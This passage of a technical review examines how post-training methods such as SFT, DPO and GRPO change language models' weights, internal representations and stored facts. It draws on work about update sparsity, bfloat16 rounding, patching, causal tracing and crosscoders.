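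The training runs differed in what determined the choice between equally good answers. The demonstrator in the SFT data knew the right letter and always named the same token for it, ignoring the digits, and the model learned to do the same. With an anchor, the model's earlier preferences determined the choice. SFT reproduces whatever pattern the demonstrations contain, so demonstrations that followed the digits should have taught the model to keep using them. The result shows what happens when the examples ignore some information, which real examples may or may not do.

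Reinforcement learning without an anchor also rerouted the information, though U, the measure of use, understates the change. U fell only to between 0.53 and 0.67 because the log-probabilities still responded somewhat to the digits. But training also shifted the odds between A1 and A2 by the same large factor after every history. With GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, the factor was about 100, so the model gave the same token for a letter almost regardless of the digits.

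For GRPO, the switch took place somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, above this range, and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, below it. Besides keeping the model close to its starting point, the anchor helped preserve the original preferences between tied answers. When Li and colleagues compared anchored and unanchored models at the same KL divergence from the reference model, the invisible part was about equally decodable in both, but the unanchored models had already lost more of these preferences.

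Information that earns no reward now may still help to earn one later. Suppose that each token reveals only whether a binary task variable and a binary nuisance variable are equal. A token then reveals the task variable only to someone who already knows the nuisance variable. Li and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a single state from token to token, in a world with this kind of entanglement. Under every objective, the networks continued to use the nuisance information to update their state. In the main world, where the task variable can be tracked without the nuisance information, SFT cut the use of the invisible part in these updates to 0.01 of the original level, although about half of that part was still decodable. The recurrent networks kept less of the unprotected information than transformers did, although Li and colleagues had predicted that they would keep more.

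### What it took to erase information

None of the ordinary training runs came close to removing the information. To find out what would remove it, Li and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training objective counteracts it.

Under SFT, this slowly erased the invisible part. Its decodability fell to 0.69 of the original after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000, while the visible part remained at 0.90. The anchored model kept almost all of the visible part, because its decisions depended on it, and 0.64 of the invisible part. Adding ordinary next-token prediction to its training raised the 0.64 to 0.79.

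Erasure therefore required sustained weight decay, and it affected only distinctions that made no difference to the reward or to next-token prediction. These distinctions were needed during pretraining to predict later tokens, but this post-training did not involve predicting them. Each weight-decay result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages over three pretrained models.

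### Why a compressed spectrum does not show loss

Researchers often summarise a network's activations by their spectrum, the variance along each of the main directions in which they vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten directions with equal shares of the variance have an effective rank of 10. If one direction has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.6, though all ten directions may still carry information.

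In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the results don't establish that the fall in effective rank removed some of what the model knew.

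The spectrum cannot show whether the network has lost the ignored information, because a layer's activations can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Li and colleagues showed this in a trained network by shrinking the nuisance signal to a tenth of its size and compensating where the network reads it. The signal's share of the variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, but the probes recovered as much as before and patching had the same effects. In ordinary training, the ignored information's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and in 153 of those the information remained at least 90% as decodable as before.

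The kind of probe also matters. Many probes penalise large weights, but they need large weights to pick up a small signal. In one test, shrinking the nuisance signal to 3% of its size removed no information and left an unpenalised probe's score at 0.954, whereas a penalised probe's score fell to 0.139.

Other networks rely on low-variance signals too. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to output both an easy and a hard property of its input perfectly. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that removing the ten directions with the most variance from the language model Pythia-1B left its accuracy on science questions essentially unchanged, at 85% compared with 84% before. Keeping only those ten directions reduced it to 23%.

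### The cost of reading a scaled-down signal

A small signal can still be hard for anything new to learn from. Li and colleagues froze each trained network and trained a new linear readout on a task that depended on the nuisance variable. They counted the steps it needed to reach 95% of the attainable reward:

| Frozen network | Steps for a new readout |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 154–244 |
| After anchored training | 233–432 |
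| After RL without an anchor | 943–1,932, or not within 2,000 |
| After SFT | Not within 2,000 |

The readout needed more steps to learn on networks that had kept less nuisance variance, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In one network, that variance had dropped two-hundredfold. A probe could still recover the nuisance belief with an R² of 0.93, but a new readout learned no faster than it did on an untrained network.

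These results are compatible because Li and colleagues fitted their probes by least squares, which finds the best weights directly, regardless of the signal's size. Gradual training builds up the weights step by step. If a signal is ten times smaller, its weight must become ten times larger, but each step of plain gradient descent changes the weight by only a tenth as much, so learning takes about a hundred times as many steps. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight reduce this slowdown but don't necessarily eliminate it.

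A new readout may also rely more on other information. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained new classifiers on a network that had learned an easy and a hard property equally well. When both properties predicted the new label reliably, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which had more variance.

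An earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), found that fine-tuning usually left an ability in place and added a small transformation on top of it, called a wrapper. Further training revived the ability after a few gradient steps. This does not conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, because they trained only a new readout on frozen activations, while Jain, Kirk and colleagues let the whole network change. Quick recovery is good evidence that something survived, but slow recovery is weak evidence that it was erased, since the signal may only have become small.

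Where Li and colleagues did erase information, weight decay left the networks slower to relearn it than a network starting from scratch, even when the whole network could change. Relearning the nuisance task took 934 to 1,143 steps after SFT or unanchored training with weight decay, compared with 429 from scratch.

### Checks in open language models

Qwen models that have never seen these worlds can still track their hidden states when given a long sequence of tokens in the prompt. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen base models with their released post-trained versions. At the best layer, the R² of a linear probe for the belief state changed by at most 0.05. The R² for the invisible part changed by at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective rank of the later layers fell by 12 to 19%, but the invisible part's share of the variance rose, so this compression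 did not selectively remove the information one might expect a model to discard.

This comparison covers post-training as a whole. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights were trained largely to imitate the outputs of larger models, so the results are weak evidence about preference training in particular.

To isolate the effects of the reward and the anchor, Li and colleagues trained two of the base models directly with GRPO. The prompt contained a sequence from the main world, written with six letters, two for each value of the task variable. The reward again ignored which letter of a pair the model chose. With β of at least 0.3, the odds within a pair returned close to the reference model's within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, the odds first overshot, and in the one run that Li and colleagues continued, the odds took between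 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return.

Without an anchor, the small transformers had largely stopped basing their choice on the nuisance information and settled on one letter of each pair regardless of the sequence. In the Qwen models, training instead multiplied the existing log-odds by ten to twenty, so that a preference of 2 to 1 became at least 1,000 to 1. They then relied on the nuisance information far more heavily than before. The information remained decodable in every run.

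Li and colleagues attribute the difference to two effects of the same training. Rewarding a model's answers strengthens whatever preference it already has after each history. But the model uses the same weights for every history, so training can also push its preferences after all of them in one direction. In the small transformers of the main world, both effects appeared at first, and the common push became dominant before the reward stopped improving. In Qwen, the common push never became dominant. Li and colleagues had expected strengthening to dominate in the small transformers too, and they do not know why it does in a pretrained language model. For now, nobody can predict from the reward alone whether unanchored training will make a given model ignore such information or rely on it more.

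Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a partly similar comparison of SFT and DPO in ordinary text. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat itself more or less often and to agree more or less with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they identified a small set of directions in the activations and measured how far training moved them. The average overlap with the original directions was 0.939 after DPO from the base model and 0.745 after SFT. The average angle was 7.6 degrees after DPO and 25 degrees after SFT.

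This fits the finding that SFT disturbs more than DPO does, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the DPO models may have moved less simply because their behaviour changed less. On one measure of agreeing with the user, the models trained towards and away from agreement scored 0.370 and 0.342 after DPO, but 0.886 and 0.442 after SFT. Second, a rotation does not show that a model has lost information or stopped using it. The small anchored networks of Li and colleagues kept using information whose directions had rotated by at least 20 degrees.

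The experiments with known ground truth all test a single decision whose result never returns to the model's context, whereas each token a chatbot writes in a long answer changes what it reads next. No one has measured how large these effects are when developers post-train models on natural tasks. The information the reward ignored was also something the model inferred from the text it was given, such as which digit had been common recently. To keep that information, the weights must preserve a computation rather than a stored fact such as the capital of France.

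## How far the weights move and what that shows

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, so preference training cannot delete or rewrite any of it without changing them. Researchers who compared weights before and after preference training have mostly found small changes. Whether the knowledge is still intact depends on how much of it such small changes can delete or rewrite.

### Size, share changed and rank

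For a weight matrix W, the update is ΔW = W_after − W_before. Researchers describe it in three main ways.

The first measure is relative size, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where ΔW is the change in the weights and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Altaf (2026) measured it in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights. The later DPO and reinforcement learning updates were each under 0.5%.

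Another measure is the share of weights whose stored value changed at all. The third is rank, the number of independent directions in the update. Any matrix can be written as a sum

ΔW = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ bᵢᵀ

in which each term responds to one direction in the input, bᵢ, by adding one direction to the output, aᵢ, with strength sᵢ. The strengths are called singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero.

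### Most stored weights stay the same

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning or preference training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
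|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| GRPO on mathematics | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT | Three models | 6–15% |

In these figures, two values count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the figure falls from 96.0% to 71.8% for Eurus and from 81.4% to 76.0% for Tülu 3 8B, but the contrast with SFT remains.

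Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning. In both, the changes were spread about evenly across the layers and across the attention and MLP matrices. Only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the residual stream, hardly changed. In four models, the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. The changes were therefore not confined to one part of the network or to a few directions.

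Because the changes are so scattered, they can reach most neurons even when most weights stay the same. If 95% of the weights are unchanged and the rest lie at random positions, a key vector with 4,096 entries has about 200 changed ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues then froze the weights that had not changed and repeated the training. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 on five tests and the first 40.3, and 94.0% of the second model's weights matched the first's. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights inert. They estimated from the saved checkpoints of one run on mathematics that 72% of the weights had never received an update.

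### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A change must exceed half the gap, roughly |w|/256, to move a weight w to a neighbouring value.

A bfloat16 weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap, about 0.00006. The rule of thumb |w|/256 gives about 0.00008. A single training step of 0.000001 therefore doesn't change the bfloat16 value. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, in which small steps add up, and after about 60 steps in the same direction the bfloat16 value would change. If a program applies its updates directly to the bfloat16 weights, every one of those steps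 is lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such programs need higher learning rates to compensate.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute most of the unchanged weights to this rounding combined with small learning rates. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, using GRPO without an anchor. At each step about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a step is about as large as the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step would normally change the stored value only of weights smaller than about 0.0008,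 and around 95% to 98% were larger.

Raising the learning rate let more weights change, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. Reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates than SFT, which could explain much of the contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues found between the two.

The 99% figure describes a single step, so it can't be compared directly with Altaf's results, which cover whole training runs. In a first round of fine-tuning that stored the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. When Altaf kept the weights in 32 bits, no more than about one in 100,000 stayed the same, in both SFT and DPO. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight, while about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stay the same.

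These results count against the idea that most weights are inactive during training. Training updates nearly all of them, but most of the updates are too small to show up once the weights are rounded to fit the number format. The released model runs on the rounded values, so for anyone using it, those weights are unchanged.

### Whether rounding reveals a real pattern

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that the sparsity is superficial, but argue that rounding reveals a real bias in where reinforcement learning changes the weights. They counted every change in the stored value instead of using a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which can miss real changes in weights below about 0.002, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart. By this count, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

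Their explanation has three parts. Each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's output distribution only a little. The structure of the pretrained weights then directs the step away from each matrix's strongest singular directions, where a change would disturb the network most. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, so the visible ones show where training pushed the weights hardest.

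To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, of all the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They also rotated or reordered the weights of two layers in another model without changing the function the model computed. After training, the overlap with a run that started from the original weights fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

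Rounding could produce some of this pattern without any steering. Small weights change their stored value most easily, and runs that start from the same model share the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were disproportionately small. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small, so either explanation could account for the drop in overlap.

They also found that the strongest singular directions rotated much less after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and were similarly stable in two preference-trained models, one of them trained with DPO. But any small update can rotate those directions only slightly. A training experiment gives more direct support. Reinforcement learning progressed more slowly when it could change only the half of the weights most closely tied to the strongest directions than when it could change only the other half.

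Different runs can change many of the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two reinforcement learning models were nearly at right angles to each other in almost every layer.

### Why some updates are small and others are not

Mukherjee and colleagues think the training data matter most to how many weights change. Preference training often uses answers the model was already likely to give, because it wrote them or because earlier SFT taught it similar ones. DPO on data unlike the model's own output gave updates as dense as those of SFT, with 6.8% of the weights unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself left about 90% unchanged. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce sparse updates. Some of these comparisons use released models whose training settings may differ, so the learning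 rate could account for part of the difference.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, propose a reason why the data matter. Let Fᵢ be the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's own answers changes with weight i. They prove that the expected gradient for that weight satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ c √Fᵢ

where c depends on the training signal and, for SFT, on how far the example answers are from the model's own. For many weights Fᵢ is small, because changing the weight moves the scores of all the likely next tokens together and so leaves their probabilities almost the same. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them.

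DPO's gradients may also be small for another reason. Sasaki and Sato (2026) point out in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that the two answers in a pair often share many tokens, whose contributions to the gradient cancel. In models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries in the difference between the two answers' gradients were close to zero at the start of training. But Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so neither explanation alone accounts for how little the weights change by the end of training.

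Researchers disagree about how much the anchor contributes to sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model using GRPO and found that 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the anchor and 68.8% without it. They conclude that it has little effect. Zhu and colleagues, however, begin their explanation of sparsity with a limit on KL divergence. The two groups are partly discussing different things. Zhu and colleagues argue that each step stays close to the current model even without the anchor, because the model learns from its own answers and the algorithms clip large changes in probability. Removing the anchor does not test that argument.

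A limit on KL divergence also restricts some changes more than others. For a small change Δ to the weights,

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is a matrix whose diagonal entries are the Fᵢ. If the outputs are sensitive to a direction, even a small move along it costs a lot of divergence. If they are not, the weights can move a long way at almost no cost.

The anchor may still affect the model even though similar numbers of weights change with and without it. In Li and colleagues' small networks, the anchor helped determine whether a decision still depended on information that didn't affect the reward. A count of changed weights could easily miss such a difference.

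### The strongest directions and the rest

Altaf counted the singular values at least 1% as large as the biggest and found that a DPO update had 97% of the maximum rank. The difference between two random networks had 99.6%, so nearly full rank is weak evidence of a diffuse change. Altaf also calculated the stable rank, Σᵢ sᵢ² / s₁², which gives the strongest direction more influence. As a share of the maximum, it was 0.053 for the DPO update and 0.436 for the difference between the random networks. The update therefore had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

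Some of those weak directions may be rounding errors. In the DPO update of OLMo 2, only 13% of the directions were stronger than anything Altaf's simulated rounding could produce. Rounding may also partly explain the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues report.

The size and rank of a weight update are also weak evidence of what the model has learned. Altaf repeated DPO on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. On new pairs, the normally trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the model trained on the partly swapped pairs did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank.

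Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tested the strong and weak directions separately. They used rank-64 LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a low-rank update to add to each one. They split each update into a head of the 16 strongest directions and a tail of the rest, then loaded each part into the base model on its own.

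They did this for two DPO runs on artificial tasks with checkable answers. One run was biased towards tasks with short, direct solutions, and the other towards tasks that need several steps. The table gives accuracy under the standard wording, both on tasks like those in training and on less familiar ones.

| Part loaded | Direct run, familiar | Direct run, unfamiliar | Multi-step run, familiar | Multi-step run, unfamiliar |
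|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Whole update | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The tail alone barely changed the model. The head alone changed it a great deal but did not reproduce the trained model. In the direct run, the head alone cut accuracy on familiar tasks to 0.7%, and adding the tail raised it to 22.6%, so the tail matters when combined with the head.

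A tail from the other run did not have this effect. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined one run's head with the other run's tail, the model's scores differed from those of the head alone by only about three percentage points on average.

They also restricted the updates during training, keeping only the head or only the tail after every step. In the direct run, training only the head gave 16.3% on familiar tasks, compared with 27.8% for unrestricted training and 13.9% for the base model. On unfamiliar tasks it gave 1.0%, below the base model's 6.8%. Training only the tail gave exactly the base model's average scores in both runs. The model had probably learned almost nothing, because each step removed the 16 strongest directions before they could grow, so this result is weak evidence about what the tail could learn. Still, neither restriction reproduced the result of full training.

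These experiments used LoRA and narrow tasks, so the head and tail may divide differently when developers train all the weights on ordinary preference data. But the experiments do show that the weakest parts of an update can't be dismissed as noise just because they have little effect on their own.

### Why a small update does not show that knowledge is intact

Small changes to many weights can add up. Suppose that a neuron's key vector k has 4,096 entries of about 0.02, that each entry of its input x is 1 or −1, and that training changes every entry of k by one bfloat16 step, 0.000122. If each change has the same sign as the corresponding input, the dot product x·k rises by 0.5. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and x·k typically shifts by about 0.008. Both updates change each weight by about 0.6%, but the first could activate a previously inactive neuron. The near-identical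 weights that Lee and colleagues found after DPO on GPT-2 medium are therefore compatible with a large change in behaviour.

A small update can also replace a single fact. Let V be the matrix whose columns are an MLP's value vectors, and let a be the list of its neurons' activations for the prompt "The capital of France is". The layer adds Va to the residual stream. Now change V by

ΔV = d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

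The layer's output changes by exactly d for this prompt and does not change for a prompt whose activations are at right angles to a. If d points from "Paris" towards "Rome", the model may now answer "Rome" while most of its other answers stay the same.

Such an edit has a rank of one and a size of ‖d‖ / ‖a‖. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and typical weights of 0.02, an edit where d has length 4 and a has length 20 is about 0.5% of the size of V. That is close to the upper limit that Altaf reports for DPO in OLMo 2. Methods for editing facts in language models use such updates. Ordinary training can produce them too, because the gradient of V from a single token is also one vector times aᵀ. A preference pair that rewards a false statement could therefore push the weights towards replacing a fact.

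Altaf's experiments show that a weight update of ordinary size can badly damage a model. Altaf added random numbers to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B's base model, scaled to match the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the chat model produced by the real update scored 64.5%. Altaf was responding to an argument that post-training must be superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weight matrices. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, but the random one changed it by only 0.5% despite the large drop in accuracy.

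The random update was as large as the change from all of post-training, which is usually much larger than the change from DPO alone. The test measured problem solving, so the fall in accuracy does not show that the model lost facts. But it does show that keeping a weight change within the normal size for post-training does not guarantee that the model will still work.

A large change in the weights doesn't prove that the model lost knowledge either. Zhu and colleagues' rotations altered the weights of whole layers without changing what the model computed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparser updates may explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than SFT does. This is plausible, because random changes of a given kind usually do less harm when they are smaller. But an update's effect on a particular fact depends on whether the update lines up with the activations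 that retrieve that fact, and the update's size, its rank and the share of weights it changes don't measure this.

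## Whether factual knowledge stays in place

The size of a weight update doesn't show which facts survived it, so researchers have also compared how models handle the same facts before and after post-training. They have copied activations from one model into the other, looked for features that only one of them has, and tested what the trained model still gets right. Most of the evidence suggests factual knowledge largely survives, but very little of it isolates preference training, since nearly all of it concerns SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, or post-training as a whole.

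### Mapping where a fact affects the answer

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions of each. One was the developer's Instruct model, and the other was one that a different group had trained from the same base using SFT alone.

Du and colleagues gave the model prompts containing four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a fifth for it to label. They paired true and false statements that differed only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched the residual stream from the true statement into the run on the false one, at a single layer and token, and recorded log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. This log ratio is high if the patched activation made the model treat the false statement as true.

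Repeating this for every layer and token and averaging over the pairs gave a map of where the information affected the answer. In every model, the strong effects were at the subject, the object and the last token. For Llama, the base model's maps had these correlations with those of the post-trained models:

| Statements | Pairs | Base and SFT | Base and Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 238 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
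| A city is not in a country | 215 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| One number is larger than another | 406 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| One number is smaller than another | 487 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 25 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | 33 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Facts taken from the SFT data | 55 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The last row matters because post-training might have left the other facts alone only because its data didn't include them. All but one of the Mistral correlations were above 0.96. The exception, −0.08, was for an SFT model that labelled most of the false statements in that dataset TRUE even without patching.

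These figures probably overstate how closely the maps agree. Before correlating the maps, Du and colleagues divided the range of values into 20 steps and set the lower half to zero. Two maps with zeros in the same places correlate strongly even if their other values differ somewhat. In the Llama comparisons, the largest difference at a single layer and token was between 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging also hides individual facts, so a model could lose a few of them with little effect on its map. The maps for comparing numbers, a task that relies more on calculation than memory, agreed about as well as those for cities, so the method may mostly show how information flows through a prompt of a given form.

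### What transfers between the two models

Du and colleagues also patched activations between the base and post-trained models. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. The new representations don't necessarily contain new facts, since the post-trained model may encode a fact it already had in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

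The successful transfers are evidence that the post-trained model's later layers can use the information the base model computed about a statement. Because the copied activation already contains that information, the experiment does not test whether the post-trained model's earlier layers still retrieve the fact on their own.

The two models also largely share a truthfulness direction, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Du and colleagues used the direction as a probe, fitting it on five datasets and testing it on a sixth. On the Llama Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own probe. Adding or subtracting the direction to or from a model's activations can also flip its answer between TRUE and FALSE. The base model's direction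 shifted the Instruct model's answers by 66% to 90% of the maximum possible, compared with 62% to 88% for the Instruct model's own direction.

The refusal direction, which affects whether a model declines a request, behaved differently. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made that model refuse 85%. This difference doesn't show that preference training changed the direction after SFT, because the Instruct model wasn't trained from that SFT model. Post-training as a whole seems to have changed what makes the model refuse much more than how it represents truth.

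### Where information acts and where it is stored

Patching shows where information affects the answer, although Du and colleagues describe their maps as showing where knowledge is stored. In the earliest layers, the activation at a subject token contains little more than the token itself, so copying it from the Paris prompt into the Seattle prompt mostly just replaces one city's name with the other. A strong effect there would show that the model uses the city's name, but not where in the weights the fact about that city is stored.

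In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a related method, causal tracing, predicts where researchers can change a fact. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject, then restores the original activations at chosen layers. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A layer's tracing effect is how much of the lost probability returns when its activations are restored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one.

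Tracing did not predict where the edits worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

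Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it, and that these places can differ. Many layers may be able to supply a fact even if only some normally do.

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model keeps information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used a preference objective similar to DPO to make a model more truthful while changing only the output of selected attention heads. Editing 16 heads that probes had linked to truthfulness worked about as well as training all the heads. Editing 16 heads chosen at random from the 1,024 often worked about as well too. When they edited one head at a time, five of the 24 heads they tried were each enough. If an edit can succeed in so many places, its success doesn't show that the model normally keeps the information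 there, and a mismatch between tracing and editing doesn't show that tracing found the wrong place.

Swapping weights gives more direct evidence of where a model retrieves a fact than swapping activations. An activation carries information from earlier layers and tokens, so patching it can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost nothing.

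At the last token, the original model needed attention weights from a model trained on the same kind of task, though not necessarily on the same facts. It also needed MLP weights from the final layers of a model trained on those facts. This fits the view that MLPs hold facts, and the two positions match two of the three that Du and colleagues found. However, Nief and colleagues studied facts added by SFT, and facts learned earlier may be stored differently.

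Two studies of unlearning also suggest that location matters. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) used causal tracing and weight swaps to locate MLP layers in models that process images and text, and found that these layers were important for selectively removing what the models knew about particular people. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained invented personal details into weights they had chosen in advance, so they already knew the location. An unlearning method restricted to those weights removed email addresses more durably than three methods that had to find the weights themselves, which hardly distinguished the right weights from the rest. One of the three edits layers that earlier tracing work had identified, but the chosen weights were scattered at random through most of the network, so this was not a fair test of whether tracing can find facts that a model learned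 through ordinary training.

The maps from Du and colleagues are therefore good evidence that post-training leaves the route from a fact to an answer largely unchanged, but weaker evidence about the weights. Training could have changed a fact's content without moving it, as the rank-one edit does when it replaces "Paris" with "Rome" in the same MLP layer.

### Features that only the chat model has

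Patching tests facts that a researcher has chosen in advance. A crosscoder instead searches for differences between two models without a list of what to look for. It learns a single dictionary of features for both, where a feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept. For each token x, it computes how active each feature j is, f_j(x), from both models' activations, and then reconstructs them as

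h_base(x) ≈ b_base + Σⱼ f_j(x) d_j,base

h_chat(x) ≈ b_chat + Σⱼ f_j(x) d_j,chat

The activity f_j is the same for both models, but each feature has a separate direction d in each model. The b terms are constants. If d_j,base has a length near zero and d_j,chat does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Crosscoders need some pressure to use few features at a time, and the original design adds a penalty for each active feature:

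f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

This penalty can produce false chat-only features in two ways. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty may shrink its base direction to zero, and the crosscoder then fails to reconstruct that part of the base activations. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together. The penalty is exactly the same for this pair as for one shared feature, because it adds the lengths of the base and chat directions.

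Minder and colleagues detected such cases by measuring how much each feature labelled chat-only helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the original design labelled chat-only were also present in the base model. The team then trained a crosscoder without the penalty on length, keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features active, on average, for each token. This discourages splitting a concept in two, because the two features would use up two of the limited places. Most of the features that this version labelled chat-only passed the same test.

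The features that passed were mainly about conversation. Some responded to different kinds of harmful requests, and others to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, or requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of the user's and model's turns.

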